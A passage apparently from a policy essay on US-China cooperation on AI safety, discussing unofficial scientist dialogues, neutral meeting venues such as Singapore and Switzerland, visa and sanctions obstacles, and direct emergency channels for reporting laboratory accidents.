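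A formal version of the fuller design would be much harder to agree on, because Beijing would have to approve in advance a way around its own future orders, and few governments would do that willingly. The unofficial route is therefore more likely to last if nobody negotiates it. Officials in each capital could get to know the scientists who attend the dialogues, and avoid interfering with those dialogues when relations are bad. An article on China-US Focus argues for including companies and other experts in the exchange alongside officials. Camp and Bachman want more engineers and industry specialists at unofficial talks. Either change would add people who could pass on a warning.

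A third country is most useful as a place to meet. Guest and colleagues recommend somewhere comfortable and easy to reach, with simple visa rules, that neither side sees as the other's territory. They suggest Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both powers. Switzerland hosted the 2024 talks in Geneva, and Singapore's government has already brought scientists from both countries together. Visa rules matter because visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash. American sanctions on Chinese institutions cause similar trouble. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

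Joint exercises, reviews of past incidents and unofficial dialogues could all take place there. Emergency messages should go directly between the two desks, because a third government would add a step and an approval.

Even at a neutral venue, extra experts from third countries could make a meeting feel weighted against China. Guest and colleagues point out that, of the ten countries that produced the most AI research in a 2022 count, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear American ally. Britain got both powers to sign a declaration on AI safety at its 2023 summit, so it can host a large conference. But Camp and Bachman list Britain and Japan as partners for Washington if cooperation with China fails, and Britain has since tested a Chinese model jointly with CAISI. Chinese engineers would therefore probably prefer Singapore to London for reviewing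 an accident at an American laboratory.
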